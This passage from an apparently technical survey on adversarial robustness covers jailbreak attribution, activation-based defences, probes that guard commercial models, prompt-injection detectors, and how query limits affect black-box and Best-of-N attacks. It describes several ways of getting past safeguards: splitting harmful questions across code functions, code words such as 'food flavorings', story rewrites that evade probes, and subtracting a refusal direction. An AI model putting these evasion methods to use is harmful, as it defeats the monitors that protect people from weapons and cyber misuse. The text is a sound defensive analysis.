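As a side effect, adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradient of the loss as a picture showing which pixels most affect a classifier's answer. For a standard network the picture looks like noise, but for an adversarially trained one it follows parts of the image that a person would also consider important. The example with 10,000 weak features suggests why. A robust classifier has to ignore them, so only the strong feature appears in its gradient.

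*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, reports the same effect in networks made robust by other methods. It also cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualisations.

It is possible that the causation also runs the other way, from readable gradients to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training classifiers to have readable gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. They minimised

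(ordinary loss) + k × (1 − similarity between the network's gradient and a target gradient),

adding up the second term over all classes. One simple target for the class "cat" was the difference between a typical cat image and the current image, so the gradient learned to point towards cats. Another came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The resulting classifiers were far more robust than standard ones and comparable to adversarially trained ones. Adding the same term to adversarial training improved robustness further, by up to about 5%.

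A cruder method that also works is to penalise large gradients during training, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did in work cited by Ganz and colleagues. The gradient has the same role as a linear classifier's weights, so a network with smaller gradients is harder to attack. The penalty also helps interpretability.

These experiments suggest that readable gradients are more than a by-product of robustness, but they don't show that readability itself protects a classifier. Training a network to have cat-like gradients also trains it to ignore faint patterns, which adversarial training does by other means. Readability and robustness may both come from a network's reliance on features large enough for people to see. The two don't always increase together, though. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that alignment with human perception is best at an intermediate level of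 robustness and declines in excessively robust models.

In all this work, training made the models robust, and they would have been just as robust if nobody had examined their gradients. Human understanding helps more directly when researchers use it to find weaknesses.

### Finding weaknesses from the inside

The best-known case involves CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. This led them to an attack that needs no gradients. They stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The discovery gave defenders a specific weakness to test for but did not remove it.

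The superposition work allows a similar prediction. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the overlap between classes using only the parameters of the last layer and no images. In one classifier, the overlap predicted that an attack designed to make it label a truck as a car would also lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship".

This is harder to do for language models, because a jailbreak involves a long computation over many words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace that computation with attribution graphs, which map how internal features contribute to one another and to the output. They compared the graph for a harmless prompt with the graph for an attack. Each link has a weight, and a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. For example, a path with links of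 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack weakens the second link to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, a change of 75%. Wagle and colleagues call the average change over the 20 strongest paths "path rerouting".

One study tested 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. Four attacks succeeded. Of four measures, only path rerouting correlated significantly with success (r = 0.46). The number of suppressed features did not predict success, which suggests that jailbreaks may bypass a model's safety mechanisms without switching them off. All four successful attacks moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one, for example from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Of the 11 attacks of this type, the four that succeeded had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven that failed had scores of at most 0.67.

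Four successes are too few to establish a general pattern. When Wagle and colleagues ran the analysis on 500 more pairs, the rerouting score was zero every time. The harmless and harmful prompts in these pairs had unrelated subjects, so their graphs shared no paths to compare. Needing matched prompts would be a serious obstacle for a defender, who sees only the attack and would have to write a suitable harmless version.

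Their attempt to use the graphs for defence also failed. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three features whose activation had risen most, but the model did not go back to refusing. They nevertheless state in their abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the newly active signal, so a broader intervention might still work.

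Another of their analyses is more encouraging for defenders. In layer 5 of the model, the activations for successful jailbreaks lay between those for harmless and harmful requests, but by layer 15 they were grouped with those for harmful requests. If this holds more widely, a model's activations can show that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, can use this information to detect attacks. Developers can also use it to train the model to refuse.

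### Training a model's activations

Several methods train a language model by changing its activations. In circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, the trainer pushes the activations for harmful requests into directions unrelated to the original ones, so that the model can't continue with a harmful answer. In latent adversarial training, the trainer plays an attacker who can alter the activations directly. If h stands for the activations and d for a change of limited size, the aim is to choose parameters that minimise

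the largest possible value of L(h + d).

The trainer doesn't need to find a prompt that would cause the change. But Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can do well against fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) did include adaptive attackers. Irpan and colleagues proposed activation consistency training in 2025, and this paper applies it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method uses pairs of prompts. For jailbreaks, one prompt asks for something harmful directly, and the other disguises the same request, for instance as a chemistry professor's question about lab safety. For prompt injection, one prompt contains the user's task with clean data, and the other has a hostile instruction inserted into the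 data.

Both prompts end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The trainer compares the activations at these tokens and minimises

the sum, over all layers and shared tokens, of |h_new(disguised) − h_old(direct)|²,

where h_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model and h_new from the model in training. (For prompt injection, the prompt with clean data takes the place of the direct request.) The original model usually refuses the direct request. If its disguised version produces the same activations just before the answer begins, the model should refuse that as well. A second term keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to what they were.

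Shah and colleagues compared activation training with output training, in which the model learns to reproduce its original answer to the direct request, including the chain of thought. Both methods did well against fixed prompt injections on most models. For example, activation training reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 45–74%, depending on the benchmark, to less than 3%.

The adaptive tests used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a small language model, against each defended model. A prompt injection counted as successful if any of 8 attempts worked, and a jailbreak if any of 40 did. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

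| Model | Injection, no defence | Injection, activation training | Injection, output training | Jailbreak, no defence | Jailbreak, activation training | Jailbreak, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 63 | 81 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 59 | 94 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91 | 50 | 43 | 97 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 37 | 57 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 100 | 96 | 98 | 88 | 33 | 57 |

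Activation training did better than output training in most cases, but adaptive prompt injections still succeeded at least 37% of the time. Against Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded 59% of the time.

The jailbreak results are much better, though the attackers may have been too weak. Each jailbreak attacker trained on about 1,800 attempts, versus about 19,200 for each prompt injection attacker, although the jailbreak attackers were larger models. On GPT-OSS-20B with activation training, the adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time and fixed jailbreaks 4.5%. The difference is within the margin of error, but a strong adaptive attacker should do at least as well as the fixed jailbreaks, since it could reuse them. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients, who they expect may get through.

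Activation training also made the models somewhat less capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the jailbreak defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 80% to 75% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 83% to 75%.

To examine how the defence works, Shah and colleagues then replaced a defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training complied. The decision to refuse seems to form before the reasoning starts, which would make it harder to argue the model out of refusing.

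They also found that the training had shifted the activations in roughly a single direction. Adding this direction to the activations of the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and at moderate strength it caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts. Subtracting the direction from the defended model made it comply with most jailbreaks again. A developer could therefore use the direction as a defence that needs no training, but anyone who has the defended model's parameters and can find the direction could subtract it to disable the defence.

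## How well do probes on activations catch attacks on deployed language models?

Wagle and colleagues found that one small model's activations showed that a request was harmful even when the model went on to answer it. Where this holds, a provider can monitor the activations while the model runs instead of retraining the model. Probes need little enough computation to do this for every user. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of probes built for their own commercial models, with results from real traffic or from tests meant to resemble it.

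### How a probe turns activations into a score

A linear probe calculates the probability that a text is harmful as

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. This is the linear classifier from the first section with activations in place of pixels. The developer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the language model, and adjusts only w and b. The sum inside the brackets is the probe's score, and a score above zero means that harm is more likely than not.

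Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes of this kind on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt worked poorly for long inputs, because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. It worked better to keep a moving average, adding half of each new token's score to half of the previous average, and to classify the prompt by the highest value reached.

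These probes only checked prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, extended the method to replies, so that the provider can stop a harmful answer partway through. The probe then has to give a usable score at every token, and a single odd token can trigger a false alarm. To prevent this, they average the scores over the last 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the probability of harm is 20%, although the odd token alone would have given more than 99.9%. (In use, a moving average replaces the window, because it needs only one stored number.)

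The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges have the same opening and only one turns harmful later. If every token counted equally, the probe would do best by giving the shared opening a 50% probability of harm, which is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t by

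weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions),

where z(t) is the averaged score. Take a harmful exchange with scores of −2, −2 and 3 at three positions. The weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. If an exchange with the same scores is in fact harmless, the false alarm at the third position carries 98.7% of the weight, and training corrects it strongly. This suits a system in which one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

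The test set for the finished probe was about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded without the averaging or the weighting, or when the probe used fewer of the model's layers.

### What a probe costs

The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe only adds the work of computing a weighted sum of them. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights and needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times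 as many.

A larger classifier can still catch things that a probe misses. Developers therefore combine them in a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive second stage. The average cost is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the fraction of traffic passed on. Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues had built a cascade whose first stage was a small language model with about a third of the second stage's cost, and about 10% of traffic went further. Counting the second stage's cost as 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a probe, the first stage costs almost nothing and 5.5% of traffic goes further, so the average is 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier figure and agrees with the saving they report.

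When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On the test exchanges, this kind of combination caught more attacks than either part alone, and more than a combination of two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks.

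A cascade also has a weakness that doesn't show up in tests on a fixed set of attacks. If an attacker keeps the probe's score low, the larger classifier never checks the attack. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes beat its second stage alone, but cautioned that this advantage might not last if attackers found the first stage easier to fool. They had not tested any of those probes against people who were targeting them.

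### Anthropic's four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides part of the missing test. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

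The oldest system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers exploited the separation. Some scattered a harmful question across several functions in code and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the prompt. The three later systems evaluate the reply together with the prompt.

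| System | Relative cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

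The system with the probe guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran it on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without acting on them. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the normal detail.

Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the four systems, but a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up at random and m is the expected number in 198,000 queries, the probability of finding one or none is exp(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 2.5% when m is 5.6. The matching calculation for the lower limit gives an m of 0.025. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and its upper end is worse than the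 result for the oldest system.

The count can't separate the system from the cascade without a probe either. Together, red-teamers found six vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries, and 26% of those queries went to the system with the probe. If both systems were equally robust, that system would have one or none of the six with a probability of

0.74⁶ + 6 × 0.26 × 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.51.

So a result this good would occur about half the time even if the probe added no robustness. The evidence for evaluating the prompt and reply together is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If all four systems were equally robust, those three would have so small a share of the vulnerabilities less than 5% of the time.

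Even these calculations depend on the favourable assumption that every query is an independent try under the same conditions. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the red-teamers the earlier questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that answered most of the questions. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In addition, a bounty's results reflect only the people who take part. Experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported an automated attack on classifiers of this kind.

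The evidence that probes save computation is much stronger than the evidence that they improve robustness. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. Adding the probe may slightly increase refusals. The system with the probe refused 0.050% of traffic and the cascade without one refused 0.036%, but the two figures come from different periods.

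In the same announcement, Anthropic says probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming didn't test this claim separately, since participants attacked the whole system. Attackers who deliberately target a probe can evade it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to detect than requests about weapons of mass destruction because they look much like legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only what the user sends.

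The main concern was inputs unlike the training data, especially very long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a harmful request next to several repositories of harmless code. Suppose the request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, and the other 899,950 tokens score −1 each. The average over the whole prompt is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result gives 5.

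The probe they selected works in this way. For each window, it calculates

window score = (sum of a × v) / (sum of a),

where v is a token's harm score and a is a learned weight for how much that token matters. A small neural network first transforms the activations, so this is no longer a purely linear probe. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short inputs, because training an attention probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier.

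| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
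| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The new design almost solved the problem of long inputs, but it made little difference to the detection of attacks rewritten as stories. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once as a narrative, and a further check confirmed that the resulting answer was still harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this "adaptive red teaming", but the attacks were not adaptive in the sense used so far, because nothing in the process responded to the probe. An earlier version, in which an attacking model was told whether each jailbreak had worked, did not do significantly better. The probe still missed 42% of the attacks, and an attacker who had studied it would presumably evade it more often.

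A more sensitive probe would catch more of these attacks but would also raise more false alarms. One variant, a linear probe with a moving average, missed only 14% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by assuming that a false alarm on an ordinary prompt is ten times as bad as a missed attack, which is reasonable for a product in which nearly every prompt is harmless.

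This cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. Prompts with very low probe scores pass, those with very high scores count as attacks, and only the rest go to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

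Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that such a reduction may be impossible. They see probes as one layer of protection, to be combined with measures aimed at users.

### Detecting prompt injection

A probe for harmful content is of little use against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. "Forward this message to the accounts department" is a normal request from the user and an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, therefore tried to detect a change in the model's task. Their detector, TaskTracker, records the activations at the last token twice, once after the user's request and again after the model has also processed the outside text. It then applies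 a linear probe to the difference:

change = h(request and outside text) − h(request).

The probe was trained on passages with harmless instructions inserted, such as trivia questions, and tested on passages containing jailbreaks and malicious requests. On six language models, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.99. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passage containing an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

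TaskTracker's probes might have reacted to any question in the outside text, so one experiment compared passages that instructed the model to answer a question with passages that only mentioned the same question, as in "you may be wondering". A probe on an early layer of one model could hardly distinguish the two (0.58), but a probe on a later layer did so almost perfectly (0.997). In another experiment, the signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected instruction as when it followed it. TaskTracker therefore detects that the model has registered an instruction, whether or not the attack succeeds.

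Abdelnabi and colleagues also wrote two attacks against their own detector, and both failed. One presented the injected instruction as a step towards the user's task, and the other told the model to lie about having received it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test, a public contest that much of the same team organised. Participants wrote emails to try to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for. They knew how each defence worked, received feedback on every attempt and could try again without penalty. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

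The table gives results from the first phase. The share of teams is for the hardest task, in which teams had to make an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email. The number of attempts is an average over all tasks and counts only teams that succeeded. The false positive rates come from a sample of 1,000 real emails from Enron.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Harmless emails flagged |
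|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported | 10.0% |

TaskTracker did better than the commercial text classifier but worse than a language model prompted to look for injections, which costs more to run. The 44% doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 0.99, because even if an attacker gets past a defence only 1% of the time, 159 independent attempts give an 80% chance of at least one success. When the organisers later replayed every first-phase email that had made the assistant call its sending tool, TaskTracker caught between 76% and 95% of them, depending on which language model supplied the activations.

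The organisers took TaskTracker's activations from Microsoft's Phi models even when the assistant under attack ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the detector reads a separate model in this way, an attacker only needs an instruction that the assistant's model follows but the separate model overlooks. A provider that probes its own model might do better, because an attacker would then have to make that model follow an instruction without leaving a trace of it in the model's activations.

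Attacks that evaded the defences seemed to be less effective. Of the emails that a defence caught, 19% had triggered the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect for jailbreaks. Two attacks that disguised both the question and the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the detector may therefore receive a worse answer, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

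In the contest's second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had made several changes at once, including different models behind TaskTracker, different instructions for the judge and a new list of blocked phrases, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. The combined defences also flagged one in ten of the harmless Enron emails, which would make them hard to use as they stood.

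### False alarms at the scale of a product

Developers now use probes and similar classifiers to decide who gets the full abilities of their strongest models. According to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitors three categories of cyber misuse with probes and also restricts the model to vetted partners. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.)

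Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, describes a classifier that detects cybersecurity requests and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a milder response than refusal. Anthropic concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but this judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, not probes in particular. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the classifiers will still block some harmless uses, although they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at its launch.

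Anthropic's measurements make the first section's calculation about false alarms more realistic. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are real attacks, and its system flags 0.05% of them, the rate for the cascade with a probe. The system would flag 5,000 exchanges, of which at most 100, or 2%, would be real attacks. For half of the flagged exchanges to be real attacks, the system would have to catch all 100 while flagging only 200 exchanges, or 0.002%.

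The number of attacks is an assumption, but the flag rate still limits the share of flags that can be real attacks, because flagged attacks can't outnumber the attacks that took place. A single flag is therefore a good enough reason to withhold one answer or pass the request to a weaker model, but a poor reason to close an account. An alarm from the probe alone is even weaker evidence. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the probe would send 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges to the second stage, far too many for people to review.

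### Is a probe a form of interpretability?

Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research, and Abdelnabi and colleagues describe TaskTracker as a use of interpretability for security. The main reason to expect a weighted sum of activations to work as a probe is that models represent features as directions in their activations.

A probe outputs a number without explaining it, and nobody can read the reason from its 188,416 weights. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses this information to decide what to say. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as Shah and colleagues did when they added and subtracted a direction linked to refusal. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what TaskTracker's activations capture. The activations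 may reflect the meaning of the tasks, or only structural traces of where instructions occur in the text. Even early layers carry some signal, which could point to the second possibility.

If interpretability means finding out how a model computes its outputs, a probe is better described as a classifier with privileged access to the model. Its developers have to test it to find out which attacks it misses, whereas AmI's designers could say which facial features their detector relied on, and so what an attacker would have to imitate or avoid. Kramár and colleagues could explain from the formula why the probe failed on long inputs, since averaging dilutes a short passage. But they could not similarly explain why rewriting a request as a story hid it from the probe so often, so they had no principled way to predict which other disguises would work.

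## How much does it help to limit queries and outputs?

Some of the defences described so far failed only after repeated attempts. Carlini needed a median of 25 tries per photograph to get past AmI, and the teams that beat TaskTracker needed an average of 159. Both detectors would have done much better against attackers limited to ten queries. A provider can also reveal less in each answer, so an attacker learns less from each query. These limits help less when an attack needs fewer queries, and attacks on image classifiers need far fewer than they did in 2017.

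### Measuring a gradient from outside

An attacker who sees only scores has to measure the gradient. The simplest way, which *ZOO* (2017) applied to one input value at a time, is to move the value up and down by a small amount h and compare the results:

gradient for input i ≈ (L(x with input i raised by h) − L(x with input i lowered by h)) / 2h.

Estimating a gradient takes two queries per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and strong attacks take many gradient steps. *ZOO* reduced the number of queries by updating single values without waiting for a full gradient, but it still needed many. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) lists 15,631 queries for ZOO's untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and 2.11 million for its targeted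 attacks, which must produce one particular label.

Attackers can succeed with a much rougher gradient. For the linear classifier from the first section, getting 70% of the signs right is enough to bring the score from +2 to zero, because 0.05 × 100 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 2. Rough gradients also work against real image classifiers. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an attack succeeds more than 70% of the time if it gets the signs right for the largest 20–30% of gradient values.

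Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, therefore estimated the whole gradient at once. They added a random pattern u to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the two results:

gradient ≈ average over many patterns of u × (P(x + su) − P(x − su)) / 2s,

where P is the probability of the label the attacker wants and s is a small step. A pattern that raises this probability pulls the estimate towards itself, and one that lowers it pushes the estimate away. They put the saving over pixel-by-pixel methods at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

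### Searching with labels alone

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a classifier that returned only a label. They started from a picture that already had the label they wanted and added random noise to copies of it. They used the share of noisy copies that kept the label as a substitute score, but each score took many queries.

*RayS* (2020) describes a method that needs fewer queries and doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker picks a direction that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and finds the distance at which the label changes. The attacker then reverses the direction for one block of the image and makes a single query at the old distance. If the label is still wrong, the boundary may be closer in the new direction, and a binary search finds the new distance. If the label is right again, the attacker discards the change. The blocks get smaller as the search goes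 on, and the attack succeeds once the distance falls below e.

The linear classifier shows why this works. With 60% of the signs right, the boundary is 2 / (100 × 0.2) = 0.1 away, and with 70% right it is 0.05 away. The attacker never sees a score, but can tell that the signs have improved because the distance is shorter.

### What hiding the scores buys

The table compares published attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. It includes *Square Attack* (2019), which tries random square patches and uses the classifier's scores to find ones that push it towards a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3, and the others attacked ResNet-50. Both networks sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

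| Attack | What the attacker sees | Wrong label wanted | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | One in particular | 11,550 | 99% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | One in particular | 49,624 | 94% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | One in particular | 2.7 million | 90% |
| *Square Attack* | All scores | Any | 11 | 100% |
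| *RayS* | Top label only | Any | 296 | 99.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Top label only | Any | 39 | 100% |

In 2018, hiding every score made a targeted attack take about 230 times as many queries. Hiding scores helped less against untargeted attacks, and the benefit has since shrunk. *RayS*, which works without scores, reports an average of 574 queries, about eight times the 73 that *Square Attack* needed with scores in 2019. By 2026, Liu and colleagues had brought the average without scores down to 180, partly by choosing a better starting direction. That is only about 2.5 times the *Square Attack* figure, though the current gap may be somewhat larger because score-based attacks may also have improved since 2019.

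A cap on queries would have to be very low to stop such an attack. Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of photographs within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 92% within 500. They typically needed 10 to 20 queries to fool the four commercial image-labelling services they tested, which included Google's and Baidu's. If a provider hid the scores and allowed 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needed 180 per photograph could still succeed with about five photographs a day.

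Limits help more against targeted attacks, because few disturbances lead to one label chosen from a thousand, while almost any can lead to some wrong label. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a direction based on an unrelated photograph reached the chosen ImageNet class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a direction based on a photograph of that class. The attack succeeded on 40% of images within 5,000 queries when it started from one photograph of the chosen class, and on 77% when it had 30. It could also make changes of up to 0.2, four times the limit in the table.

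Limiting queries helps more when the model itself is hard to fool. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded within 5,000 queries 81% of the time against an ordinary network, but only 5.7% of the time against an adversarially trained one.

### Repeated attempts on language models

Many attacks on language models don't estimate a gradient and rely on repetition. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that sends random variations of a harmful request until the model answers one of them. They used 159 requests and checked by hand the answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful. The models are now old, so the exact rates say little about current ones, but the experiment shows how success grows with the number of attempts. For many models the results roughly fitted a power law,

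−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts allowed per request.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. From these two results, *a* is about 3.2 and *b* is about 0.28, and we can use these values to estimate the effect of other caps.

| Attempts allowed per request | Requests that succeed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
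| 10 | 18% | Calculated |
| 100 | 41% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 62% | Calculated |
| 10,000 | 78% | Measured |

Cutting the number of attempts a thousandfold, from 10,000 to 10, lowers the success rate only to about a quarter of what it was. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would imply 5% within ten and more than 99% within 1,000. The actual rate changes less with the number of attempts because some requests succeed almost at once and others still fail after thousands. A cap therefore helps mainly with requests that the model already handles well.

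The 18% is a rough estimate because it lies outside the range of the two measurements. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, although averaging over requests of different difficulty is known to produce curves of about this shape.

The effect of a cap also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an account may send 1,000 prompts a day. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request can use all 1,000 on it, with a 62% chance of success. An attacker who will accept any harmful answers can try 100 requests ten times each and expect about 18 of them to work. The provider could cap attempts per request instead, but it would have to recognise when different prompts are variations of the same request.

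A cap on attempts would have protected some models more than others. On the Claude and GPT models, 53–71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts had already succeeded within 100. On the Gemini models the share was 22–30%, so a cap of 100 would have prevented most of the successes. Making the output less random was not a reliable substitute for a cap. When Hughes and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the models' choice of tokens, the success rate fell by 28% for one model but by less than 1% for another.

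A query limit that stops one attack may not stop a more efficient one. Hughes and colleagues combined their method with another known jailbreak and reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

### A leak that providers could close

Restricting outputs worked better in a related case, where attackers wanted to copy part of a model. Each parameter they obtain brings them slightly closer to white-box access. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of language models that OpenAI offered only through a paid API.

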